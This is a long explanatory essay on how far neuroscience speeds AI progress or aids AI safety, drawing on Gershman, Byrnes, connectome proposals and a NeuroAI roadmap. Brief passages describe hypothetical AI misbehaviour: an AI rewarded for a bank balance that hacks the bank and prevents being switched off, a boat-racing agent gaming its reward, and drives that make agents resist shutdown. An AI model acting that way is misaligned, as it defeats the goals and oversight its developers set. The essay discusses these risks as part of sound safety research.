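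Backpropagation is the method that trains nearly all neural networks. It starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much each connection contributed. According to Hassabis and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s first saw what the method meant for understanding intelligence. They do not credit the method itself to a discovery about the brain. Researchers still dispute whether the brain does anything similar.

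Since then, ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) described a "minor revolution" in neuroscience, as researchers began to treat deep networks as possible theories of how brains perceive, think and act. Summerfield also co-wrote the 2017 DeepMind paper, which described ideas moving from neuroscience to AI.

The history of backpropagation suggests that neuroscience also helped AI by keeping some researchers interested in neural networks in the 1980s, when most of the field was building systems that reasoned step by step with symbols. The group that took up backpropagation worked on networks partly because they knew that the brain processes information in parallel. Sustaining this interest may have been neuroscience's largest contribution to AI, but it would be hard to repeat because all the leading AI companies now build neural networks.

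Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time and passed a summary from each step to the next, a loop that made them slow to train. The transformer dropped that loop, so computers could process all the words in a training text at once. The cortex is full of loops, so in this respect the most successful design in AI is less like the brain than the networks that came before it.

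### Why the traffic might run this way

Gershman's general explanation for the pattern is that recordings of neurons don't show the principle behind them on their own, so a researcher has to know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists have usually taken that knowledge from other fields rather than from looking at neurons. For example, they studied vision using Fourier analysis, a mathematical way of breaking a signal into waves, and borrowed models of memory from the physics of large numbers of particles.

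If Gershman is right, better microscopes and more recordings will not by themselves produce new algorithms for AI. He suggests looking instead for convergence, where engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain. Such evidence is a clue that the algorithm is on the right track. This is close to the "validation" that Hassabis and colleagues hoped for, so the two papers disagree more about neuroscience's past role in AI than about its future role.

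Gershman also thinks biology can be a useful guide for particular aims, such as saving energy. When Harvard created the Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested that its directors limit its computers to the power of a light bulb if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, but they did not do so.

His explanation has a weakness as a prediction. Neuroscientists now have many theories about learning in networks, often borrowed from AI, and these could help them recognise something in the data that earlier researchers would have missed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes the exchange between the two fields as a positive feedback loop that has accelerated both. An idea could go from AI to neuroscience and come back improved. But the seven cases above include no recent example of such an idea changing how companies train their best models.

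Citation studies are less selective than a few famous cases, though they provide little evidence about neuroscience in particular. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced references between fields from 1950 onwards and found that modern AI papers cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. In a summary of the work, Frank and colleagues also note AI's "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, finds that AI and neuroscience are still growing together, especially in research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. However, that study tracks the spread of AI into neuroscience, and using AI to study dementia doesn't help build AGI.

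Citations are an imperfect measure of neuroscience's influence on AI. An engineer who remembers an idea from a lecture on the brain may never cite it, and another may cite a famous neuroscience paper only to make an algorithm sound more natural. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the influence often went unspoken. Unspoken influence would not appear in a citation count, which also makes their claim hard to test.

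### What has driven recent progress

Recent studies of why AI has improved give neuroscience no obvious role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists computing power, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress. It estimates that the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. Of the three drivers, only algorithms leave much room for ideas from brain research.

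In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed algorithmic improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

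They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 3,360 in all, which they broke down as follows.

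| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Choosing a better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Gundlach and colleagues did not ask where the ideas came from, but everything on the list looks like engineering. The best case for neuroscience would be that it deserves some credit for attention, the central part of the transformer. If a tenth of the credit for the transformer belonged to research on attention in the brain, neuroscience would have supplied about 7% of the total gain. Someone who thinks the engineers took only the word "attention" from that research would put the share at zero.

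These figures come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers had to extrapolate far beyond that size. They also counted nothing after 2023, so they left out the training methods that taught language models to reason at length. But if nearly three-quarters of a decade's progress came from one change of design, the next such change could also outweigh all the progress made between the two, wherever the idea for it came from.

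A promising design might also be hard to recognise. The transformer's lead over the LSTM is modest in small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might do worse than alternatives at small scale but better at large scale. A university laboratory could copy a learning rule from the cortex, test it on a small network, see little benefit and abandon it, even though it would have helped a larger network. That would help explain why brain-inspired methods have had so little success, though people could offer the same explanation for a method that is useless at any scale.

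Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find an even smaller role for new ideas. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. The computing power used to train the top model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed only a factor of 7.5.

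If that pattern continued, an idea from the brain would have to compete with a huge increase in computing power. But the study covers a period that began five years after the transformer was invented, so it can't show how much of the gain from computing power depended on having the right design. Mertens and colleagues also doubt that computing power can keep growing at its past rate. If that growth slows, they expect progress at the frontier to slow and to depend more on better algorithms, and that is when an idea from neuroscience would be most useful.

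### An estimate of less than a day

The 2026 essay on emulation makes a numerical estimate from this record. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists the author as djbinder, who is probably Damon Binder. AI Frontiers' profile *Damon Binder* describes him as a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving with a doctorate in physics. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains the estimate, and the author calls the figures rough.

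The appendix asks how much sooner AGI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on brain emulation before then. Write *f* for the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *I* for the cost of the project, *S* for a year's spending on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to AI, and *T* for the number of years until AGI. Over that time neuroscience contributes *fT* years' worth of progress. The project pays for a fraction *I*/(*ST*) of the neuroscience, so it brings AGI forward by

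*fT* × *I*/(*ST*) = *f* × *I*/*S* years

How much a neuroscience project changes the date of AGI does not depend on how many years away AGI is. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but the project is a smaller share of the neuroscience done by then.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
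| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central case is 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or a little over 18 hours. The appendix labels this result "per year of AI timeline", which would make it ten times larger if AGI were ten years away. But the length of the timeline cancels out in the derivation, which supports reading the figure as the total.

The 3% is based partly on a list of twenty major innovations in deep learning. The appendix lists two of them, neural networks and convolutional networks, as strongly influenced by neuroscience, five as weakly influenced (including temporal-difference learning, experience replay and attention), and thirteen as not influenced. Its estimate, based on these ratings, is that neuroscience supplied perhaps 20% of the breakthroughs in the history of the field, about 5% in the past fifteen years and a negligible share in the past five.

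The appendix gives no method for turning the list into percentages. Counting each weak influence as a third of a strong one gives 18% for the whole list and 5% for the innovations since 2011, so its author may have used a similar weighting.

The other argument for the 3% figure is based on spending. The appendix estimates that $100 billion to $200 billion a year goes to AI research and development, and $2 billion to $4 billion to neuroscience that deals with computation. It puts the ratio at about 2% at most, though its own ranges allow anything from 1% to 4%. It argues that if neuroscience contributed far more to AI than its share of the spending, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not moving tens of billions of dollars into it.

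The author considers whether companies neglect basic research because they want quick returns, but doubts that this could explain so large a mistake. However, companies have another reason to hold back. Neuroscientists publish most of what they find, so rivals could read about a discovery without paying for the research. Low private spending is therefore only weak evidence that the research has little value for AI. Astera and Flourish have recently put much more money into brain-inspired AI, but even Astera's combined pledges of at least $1.6 billion over ten years come to less than 0.2% of what the appendix says the AI industry spends each year.

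The author's average estimate for neuroscience's contribution is 3%, but the single most likely value is 0%. A small chance of a large contribution pulls the average up. The appendix models that possibility separately. Suppose AI developers are missing something fundamental, current methods hit a wall, and neuroscience is the fastest way to find what is missing. If there is a 20% chance of such a discovery in a decade, and it would be worth five years of progress, then

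0.2 × 5 years = 1 year per decade, or 10%

The author thinks this is generous, and 10% is also the upper figure in the table. With the central spending share of 7%, a $100 million project would then bring AGI forward by 2.6 days on average, because it would have about a 1 in 700 chance of bringing AGI five years closer and would otherwise have no effect.

### How much the estimate can bear

Some of the inputs are very uncertain, but changing them one at a time still leaves a typical project with little effect on the date of AGI. Elsewhere, the essay puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year, a figure from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. According to a footnote, Claude was sceptical and thought $2 billion to $4 billion more reasonable. At $0.5 billion, the project would be 20% of a year's spending and would bring AGI forward by about two days, compared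 with less than seven hours at $4 billion.

To bring AGI forward by a year, a $100 million project would have to be nearly 500 times as useful to AI as average neuroscience research. Some projects could be several times as useful as the average, since emulation researchers study how brains compute, while most other neuroscientists have different aims. A factor of 500 is much harder to argue for unless the project has a good chance of finding something that changes how developers build AI.

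The estimate for one project doesn't carry over to neuroscience as a whole. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and AGI is ten years away, the field brings AGI nearly four months closer. At 10%, it would be a year. Four months is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but a safety researcher might care about it a lot. Someone could agree that no single grant matters and still think that a large shift in funding across the field does.

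The 3% also rests on a small historical sample. None of the thirteen innovations since 2011 on the appendix's list has a strong link to neuroscience. If each had independently had a 10% chance of such a link, there would still be about a one in four chance that none had one. With a 20% chance each, that chance would be about one in eighteen. The list is therefore consistent with neuroscience having stopped contributing, but also with it contributing something important every couple of decades.

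The ratings are open to dispute. The appendix lists dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't just memorise its examples, as having no meaningful influence from neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues say that the randomness of real neurons motivated it. Moving dropout to the "weak" column would barely change the average. But the list also counts dropout and the transformer as one innovation each, although the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a single design change can matter more than all the small ones combined.

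A past average is a poor guide to a rare event of that kind, as another part of the same appendix shows. To emulate a brain, researchers would need to learn how neurons change with experience, which AI developers might also want to know. In a favourable case, where each type of neuron can be studied separately, a million measurements might be enough, at a cost of roughly $100 million. With luck, the project in the estimate could therefore pay for the first full account of how the brain's cells learn.

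If such an account had about a one in 2,400 chance of revealing an algorithm worth five years of AI progress, the expected effect would be 0.8 days, the same as in the estimate. Better odds would mean a larger expected effect, but there are reasons to think the odds are low. The rules may depend so much on context that researchers need a hundred million measurements or more, at a cost of at least $5 billion. Knowing how single cells change also may not explain what a billion of them learn together, just as knowing how a transistor works doesn't explain a computer program.

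### The reply that neuroscience is still young

People who expect more from brain research answer the whole historical argument by attributing the small past contribution to the immaturity of neuroscience, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* does. If they are right, we can't use the past record to predict what will happen when the field has more to offer.

There is good evidence that the field is immature in this sense. According to the essay on emulation, nobody has tried to learn the full rules by which any one type of neuron changes. Researchers have known the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades but still can't emulate the worm faithfully. Gershman, too, accepts that there may be useful things left to discover about the visual system. He cites a 2021 study in which sophisticated models of the early visual areas predicted neural activity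 only slightly better than an untrained network did.

A related hope is that some existing ideas from neuroscience will become useful in AI once there is enough computing power. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* raises the possibility that some principles of how brains process information are "seeds" that might be planted in AI and might one day scale, although not all of them will. Neural networks are an example, since it took decades for computers to become fast enough to make them useful.

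Gershman offers a partial answer, arguing that neuroscience has lacked theories more than data. Researchers have studied the visual cortex closely since 1959, and he writes that they would have understood it long ago if looking at its activity were enough. If he is right, neuroscience will mature by taking more theories from AI, and much of what it finds may confirm what engineers already know.

Timing is a bigger problem for the reply. The essay on emulation predicts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, guesses that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain will come in the 2030s and that of a human brain in the late 2040s, with very wide margins of error. Useful partial results could come well before either. But the more immature neuroscience is today, the less likely it is to produce them in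 the next five or ten years, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. The reply is much stronger if current AI methods stall, because neuroscience might then have decades to catch up.

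## The view that some brain research helps safety more than capability

Brain research could change how safe AGI is, whether or not it changes when AGI arrives. Steven Byrnes thinks this depends on which part of the brain researchers understand first. If they work out how the cortex learns, AI developers get a powerful algorithm. If they work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem give rise to compassion, developers get something they could use to make a powerful AI care about people. Byrnes therefore wants some brain research to go faster and some to go slower.

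### How one part of the brain trains another

Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum do what he calls "learning from scratch": they produce useless signals at first and become useful only by learning. The genome still supplies the learning rules and the large-scale wiring between regions, much as an engineer chooses the design of a neural network before training it. But it does not supply knowledge of faces, words or tools.

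He also thinks the whole cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. A vision area would differ from a language area mainly in its inputs, its settings and the signals that train it. Similarly, transformers can learn to produce text, pictures or robot movements, depending on their training.

The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate circuits that evolved for particular jobs. Byrnes compares them to the part of tax software that spells out what to do in each case. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which often means a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably die before it learned.

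Some of these circuits compute rewards. A squirrel might get a reward signal for burying nuts and a person for gaining status, so similar learning algorithms would make each good at what it is rewarded for. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare this to the chess program AlphaZero, which got +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and developed all its strategy from that. Byrnes writes in his 2026 update, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, that a similar program, MuZero, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. He concludes that human desires, including the desire for justice, must ultimately come from inborn rewards.

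### Connecting inborn drives to learned ideas

The theory has to explain how a fixed circuit in the brainstem can respond to something a person has learned. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who co-founded the research nonprofit Convergent Research, gives an example in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires feels ashamed. But no gene can specify which of his neurons will represent "admired colleague", because the cortex forms that idea during his life.

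Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction, such as goosebumps or crying, from whatever the cortex is doing. In a simplified version, an assessor receives signals *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from neurons in the cortex, and predicts

*p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

If the reaction then happens with strength *s*, each weight changes by

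Δ*wᵢ* = *α*(*s* − *p*)*xᵢ*

where *α* sets the speed of learning. Suppose a barking dog gives a child goosebumps (*s* = 1), only the "dog" neuron is active (*x* = 1), its weight starts at zero and *α* is 0.5. After three frights the prediction has risen to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. By now the thought of a dog may be enough to set off part of the reaction, although nothing in the brainstem represents dogs.

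Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe. Researchers have found laughter circuits in rats by tickling them. A baby laughs at peekaboo. As the child grows, an assessor learns which more abstract situations have the same mixture of threat and safety, and eventually the person laughs at jokes.

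Marblestone finds the theory promising but says neither the biology nor the algorithms are fully worked out. He thinks testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Why developers might leave compassion out

Byrnes divides the possible rewards for a brain-like AGI into those it needs to become intelligent, those humans also happen to have, and those no animal has. The first kind probably includes curiosity, and he puts social drives, such as sympathy and guilt, in the second. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand people, language and science very well and carry out elaborate plans, and that everyone would call an AI with those abilities AGI.

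If Byrnes is right, no route to AGI uses the circuits behind compassion, so learning about them early would not bring AGI closer. Developers could also build AGI without ever learning about them. He expects developers to invent rewards instead, for example by rewarding an AI whenever a company's bank balance goes up. That would work well until the AI became capable enough to hack the bank. Developers could then no longer fix the problem by switching the AI off and trying again, because an AI that plans well would foresee this and prevent it.

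Studying the steering subsystem could still help capability a little, since Byrnes also locates curiosity and an inborn tendency to pay attention to human faces and speech there. But he doesn't think developers need neuroscience for these. Machine learning researchers have studied curiosity for years, and it is easy to write a program that detects speech.

### Evidence for the split

The strongest new evidence comes from counting cell types. In 2001 and 2004 the neuroscientist Richard Masland was still trying to count the kinds of neuron in the retina and cortex, and he estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that classified millions of cells by which genes were active in them. Most of the variety was in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat largely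 the same types.

Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which a region with *N* neurons has a number of cell types roughly proportional to *Nᵏ*. Doubling the neurons less than doubles the number of types in the learning regions, where *k* is below one, and more than doubles it in the steering regions, where *k* is above one. They argue that a learning algorithm can grow by adding copies of the same parts, whereas each new inborn behaviour needs parts of its own.

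Byrnes inspired this interpretation and helped with the writing, so the atlases support his theory independently but the paper does not. The atlases leave part of the theory untested, because a brain could have inborn knowledge in the connections between a few cell types, and an atlas of cell types would not reveal it.

Other evidence links particular drives to particular cells. Stimulating certain cells in rodents can cause thirst, itching or nausea. Doctors have produced despair, shame and extreme generosity in people by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again.

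Songbirds show that a reward can depend on a complicated calculation. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. As it sings, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. Byrnes would expect this if a brain trains many assessors separately, though it doesn't show that people have hundreds of them.

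### What neuroscientists dispute

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think the cortex contains inborn modules for particular kinds of thinking. Others compare it to a neural network that evolution has already partly trained. Byrnes rejects both ideas and says few neuroscientists have taken a clear position on which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

Recent work on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, seems to support the view that the brain has inborn structure. UC Santa Cruz (2025) reported that the organoids' earliest electrical activity occurs in structured patterns, although the tissue has never received sensory input. Van der Molen and colleagues, who did the study, attribute the neurons' firing order to an architecture that forms during development. Byrnes can accept this because his theory allows the genome to set up the architecture.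 To refute his theory, researchers would need to show that the cortex does something useful for an animal before it has learned anything.

Vision is a harder test for the theory because cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals that have never opened their eyes, which looks like inborn knowledge. The cells may still have learned from activity that the animal's own body produced, since waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and blocking them badly disrupts the visual cortex. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any early ability could come from early learning.

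Researchers also disagree about whether the cortex is uniform. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that the standard diagram of a cortical circuit comes from the primary visual cortex, which is perhaps the most extreme area in density and layering. They think less dense areas are unlikely to have the same connections. *Cross-Regional Gradient of Dendritic Morphology in Isochronically-Sourced Mouse Supragranular Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) found that the branching of one class of neuron changes gradually across the mouse cortex, and concluded that there is no uniform circuit. By contrast, *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (2021) argues that the many similarities between areas give enormous support to the idea of a repeated circuit.

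Byrnes treats the differences as different settings of one algorithm. He notes that the six-layered cortex gradually changes into older parts with three layers, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms. His view is plausible, but anatomy alone can't settle the question, because circuits that look different may compute the same thing.

The steering subsystem also learns more than a simple version of the theory suggests. *Hypothalamic CRH neurons represent physiological memory of positive and negative experience* (2023) reports that some stress neurons in the hypothalamus form lasting memories of places where something good or bad happened, independently of learning elsewhere in the brain. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* (2024) lists other examples, including cells in an aggression area that respond more strongly after repeated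 fights.

Byrnes expects some change in these regions and compares it to a program updating a counter. The stress neurons come closer to real learning, since they associate a place with an event. If such learning is common, a map of the hypothalamus will partly reflect that particular animal's experiences, and researchers will have to separate those effects from the inborn circuits they are looking for.

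### The 2023 argument for connectomics

In 2023 Byrnes applied the theory to brain mapping and concluded that better connectomics would probably reduce the risk from AGI. A map of the cortex mainly records what an animal has learned and shows only indirectly how it learned, just as a language model's trained weights reveal little about the training method. Hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex probably exist already, so he expects further maps to help only slightly in understanding its learning algorithm.

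Maps would help far more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where much of the inborn design is in the wiring. These regions have hundreds of circuits that each do something different, so understanding one helps little with the next. Researchers mostly study circuits that matter for a well-known disease, and they know a lot about the hunger circuits because of obesity. A connectome would cover all the circuits at once, including social circuits that nobody has had a reason to trace by hand.

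Byrnes thinks a wiring map would not be enough, because many cells in these regions communicate through neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on cells not directly connected to the ones that release them. He would also like maps of which cells release and detect neuropeptides. Researchers would still have to interpret the circuits and test their ideas with experiments. Ideally the data would come from people, because human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

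He also thinks talent is going to the wrong place. He says almost all of the best neuroscientists who are good at algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and that they study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned but rarely how the brain calculated the reward. He considers the cortex the easier problem because its design repeats.

If this is right, neuroscience on its current course will probably explain learning before it explains social drives. People would then have algorithms capable of AGI but wouldn't know how to give them compassion, even if they wanted to. Cheap brain maps could partly correct this by lowering the cost of the neglected work. There is a separate dispute over whether they could do so without also helping people who want the cortex's algorithm. Byrnes describes the whole argument as his own opinion, not a consensus, and he doesn't survey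 where these researchers work.

### Mapping five brains

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who leads the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, turned this idea into a proposal to the US government. The think tank IFP published it in 2025. They want the National Science Foundation to spend $150 million over five years on complete connectomes of five small mammals: a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies.

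The team would treat thick slabs of brain with chemicals that make them expand, so that light microscopes can resolve details that normally require an electron microscope. Protein "barcodes" would label individual neurons to help software separate each one from its neighbours. The first year would produce a ten-cubic-millimetre trial, and the second a whole male mouse brain with labels for major cell types and neurotransmitters. The third year would concentrate on reward circuits, the fourth on three more species, and the fifth on finishing the data and opening the facility to others.

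Marblestone and Payne write that mapping a mouse brain once seemed likely to take a decade and cost billions of dollars, but that new methods could soon cut the cost to about $30 million. That matches the average per brain in their $150 million budget for five brains, which includes $50 million for shared equipment.

Mapping a mouse brain for $30 million would still be an enormous advance on past work. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the cost would be less than 50 cents per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Correcting the software's mistakes by hand at close to past rates would cost far more than the whole budget. The authors also have an interest in the answer, since the project would use methods that E11 Bio is developing and a type of organisation that Convergent Research pioneered.

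The plan for AI safety relies on comparing species. Suppose voles have a connection between the cells that recognise a partner and the cells that produce a reward, and mice lack it. That connection might be part of the vole's bonding drive. Neuroscientists could switch it off in living voles to see whether they stop bonding, and AI researchers could write a reward function with the same structure and see how a learning system behaves under it. The proposal includes a public "motif discovery" event at which alignment researchers would search the maps for circuits like this.

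With only one brain per species, a difference between a vole and a mouse could be a difference between individuals rather than species. The two mice would help only partly, because they also differ in sex. The maps would therefore be more useful for suggesting which circuits to study than for proving what those circuits do. Some of the species also cooperate in ways that people might not want from an AI, since a drive to bond with a partner or colony is not a drive to treat everyone well.

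### Eight routes from neuroscience to safety

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluated eight routes, including the search for inborn rewards, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a technical roadmap for neuroscientists and funders. They preferred routes that would help safety without greatly increasing capability. Most of the routes aim at robustness (coping safely with unexpected inputs), specification (getting an AI to do what people mean) or assurance (checking that it works as intended). Some aim to simulate a whole mind or animal, with all its safety-relevant properties.

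| Route | Main aim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Robustness | Recordings of many neurons responding to many images or sounds |
| Simulate an animal's brain and body together | Simulation | Brain activity and behaviour recorded together, and virtual bodies |
| Simulate a brain in biological detail | Simulation | Connectomes and measurements of how neurons behave |
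| Build better models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance | Large sets of psychological tasks and better tools for programming with probabilities |
| Train AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Recordings from people as they do tasks |
| Train AI through stages like those of evolution | Specification | Simulated worlds with several competing goals |
| Work out the brain's reward and loss functions | Specification | Brain and behavioural data, and comparisons between species |
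| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI | Assurance | Access to AI models' internal workings |

The roadmap gives the most technical detail on the senses. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program confidently label a picture of a chihuahua as a microwave. More computing power helps, but on two standard collections of small images, the most robust networks still did worse than people, despite taking about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5.

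Mineault and colleagues propose building a "digital twin" of an animal's visual system. Researchers show mice thousands of images while recording thousands of neurons, then train a network to predict each neuron's response. The network has a shared core that processes the image and a separate set of weights for each neuron. If the core becomes accurate enough, researchers can study it instead of the animal to learn what makes the animal's vision robust, and then try to build that into an AI. This approach needs a lot of data. After decades of research on the primary visual cortex, two neuroscientists estimated that 85% of what it does was still unexplained.

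The roadmap proposes copying selected human abilities rather than the whole brain, because people also go to war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. But this requires knowing how those abilities work. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by a co-author of the roadmap, acknowledges that nobody understands well why people resist trick images, how the brain balances competing rewards, or how people simulate other minds in order to cooperate.

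The authors also accept that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to influence AI in time. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Over five years, that means about twice as many neurons with electrodes and nine times as many with imaging, but 64 to 1,000 times as much computing power. They propose spending much more on tools and data and pursuing the routes in parallel.

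Since then, brain mapping and digital twins have made the clearest progress. Mapping has become cheaper, though no one has finished a connectome of a whole mammal brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a digital twin of mouse visual cortex and applied it to a cubic millimetre of tissue with more than 70,000 recorded neurons and 500 million mapped synapses. The twin predicts what neurons do, but using it to make an AI harder to fool is a further step.

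Research on the brain's rewards has led to the cell-type findings and identified more hypothalamic circuits, but it has not produced a reward function that a developer could use. Neuroscience methods for looking inside AI models are closest to practical use because researchers can apply them to existing models without waiting for new brain data.

### Would any of it work on a language model?

Language models get most of their abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote. Companies then adjust the models with rewards, often based on which answers people prefer. Nothing in this process resembles a brain that learns from inborn drives throughout life, so a detailed account of the vole's bonding circuit might have no obvious use in it. Marblestone concedes that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety.

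Byrnes replies that the methods that make today's models fairly obedient will not work on the kind of AGI he expects, which would learn continually and plan using its own model of the world, as brains do. Language models behave in recognisably human ways largely because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would do whatever it had learned would bring rewards, and would keep learning after it left its makers' control. He thinks the effects of good early training would eventually wear off, as those of a good upbringing can when children grow up and move to a distant city, so the reward function would matter more.

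Byrnes's example of something language models couldn't do was to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He wrote this in early 2026, and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. If they continue to improve without becoming more brain-like, this reply will be much weaker.

Another reply is that rewards matter for language models too. Chen and Macosko argue that developers train a powerful learner first and add alignment afterwards, using a single reward model inferred from people's preferences. Brains have many drives that check one another, and alignment may be difficult partly because AI has nothing similar. Marblestone and Payne add that training on approval changes a model's outward behavior but may leave its hidden goals unchanged.

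This makes the general idea more likely to transfer, but it weakens the case for brain maps, because developers could try giving a model many competing rewards now, without knowing how any animal's rewards are wired. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which an internal drive makes an AI agent lose interest in cues that no longer help it persist, and makes it explore when familiar behaviour stops working. The paper calls its analogy with biology functional rather than mechanistic, meaning that it copies what drives do but not how neurons produce them. A drive linked to an agent's own persistence could also make the agent harder to switch off, so a brain-like drive isn't automatically safe.

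The roadmap offers a third reply, since some of its routes don't depend on rewards. A method for finding out what a group of neurons represents may work on a language model even if the model learns very differently from a brain. This reply supports some kinds of neuroscience, but not the mapping of the hypothalamus that Byrnes most wants.

Even for a brain-like AGI, copying the human arrangement might not be enough. Chen and Macosko point out that people's inborn taste for high-calorie food served them well until they invented refined sugar. Similarly, an AI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. An AGI could change its surroundings far more than people have, and could find many more ways to satisfy a drive without serving its purpose. Marblestone accepts that a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself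 might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

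## The view that brain emulation could delay or replace other kinds of AGI

In the simple model of routes and ingredients, knowledge of the brain can make AGI arrive sooner or leave its date unchanged, but only people's decisions can delay it. The best-known plan for delaying it is to emulate human brains first. Emulated people would then do much of the work expected of AI, while governments held back every other kind of AGI.

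The idea predates today's language models. *Whole Brain Emulation*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists one from March 2010 that argued for pursuing emulation to safeguard humanity's future. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), published in the journal *Informatica*, also made the case and compared emulation with brain-like AGI and with AGI that programmers design from scratch. In 2023, participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discussed a plan by the researcher known as davidad to emulate a person before 2040.

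### What emulated people could do

Programmers who design an AGI from scratch have to specify fairness or happiness in terms a machine can use, or find a way for it to learn them, whereas an emulated person would have whatever values the original person had. Eth also expects small mistakes to matter less in an emulation, because brains tolerate small disturbances. He thinks psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Even a malicious emulation might do limited harm, because the world already had seven billion minds of human ability when he wrote, and none had taken it over.

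Emulated people could then work on alignment. The 2023 dialogue describes the attraction as running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. Eth adds that some alignment methods train an AI on human judgements, which emulated people could supply much faster. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as biological humans.

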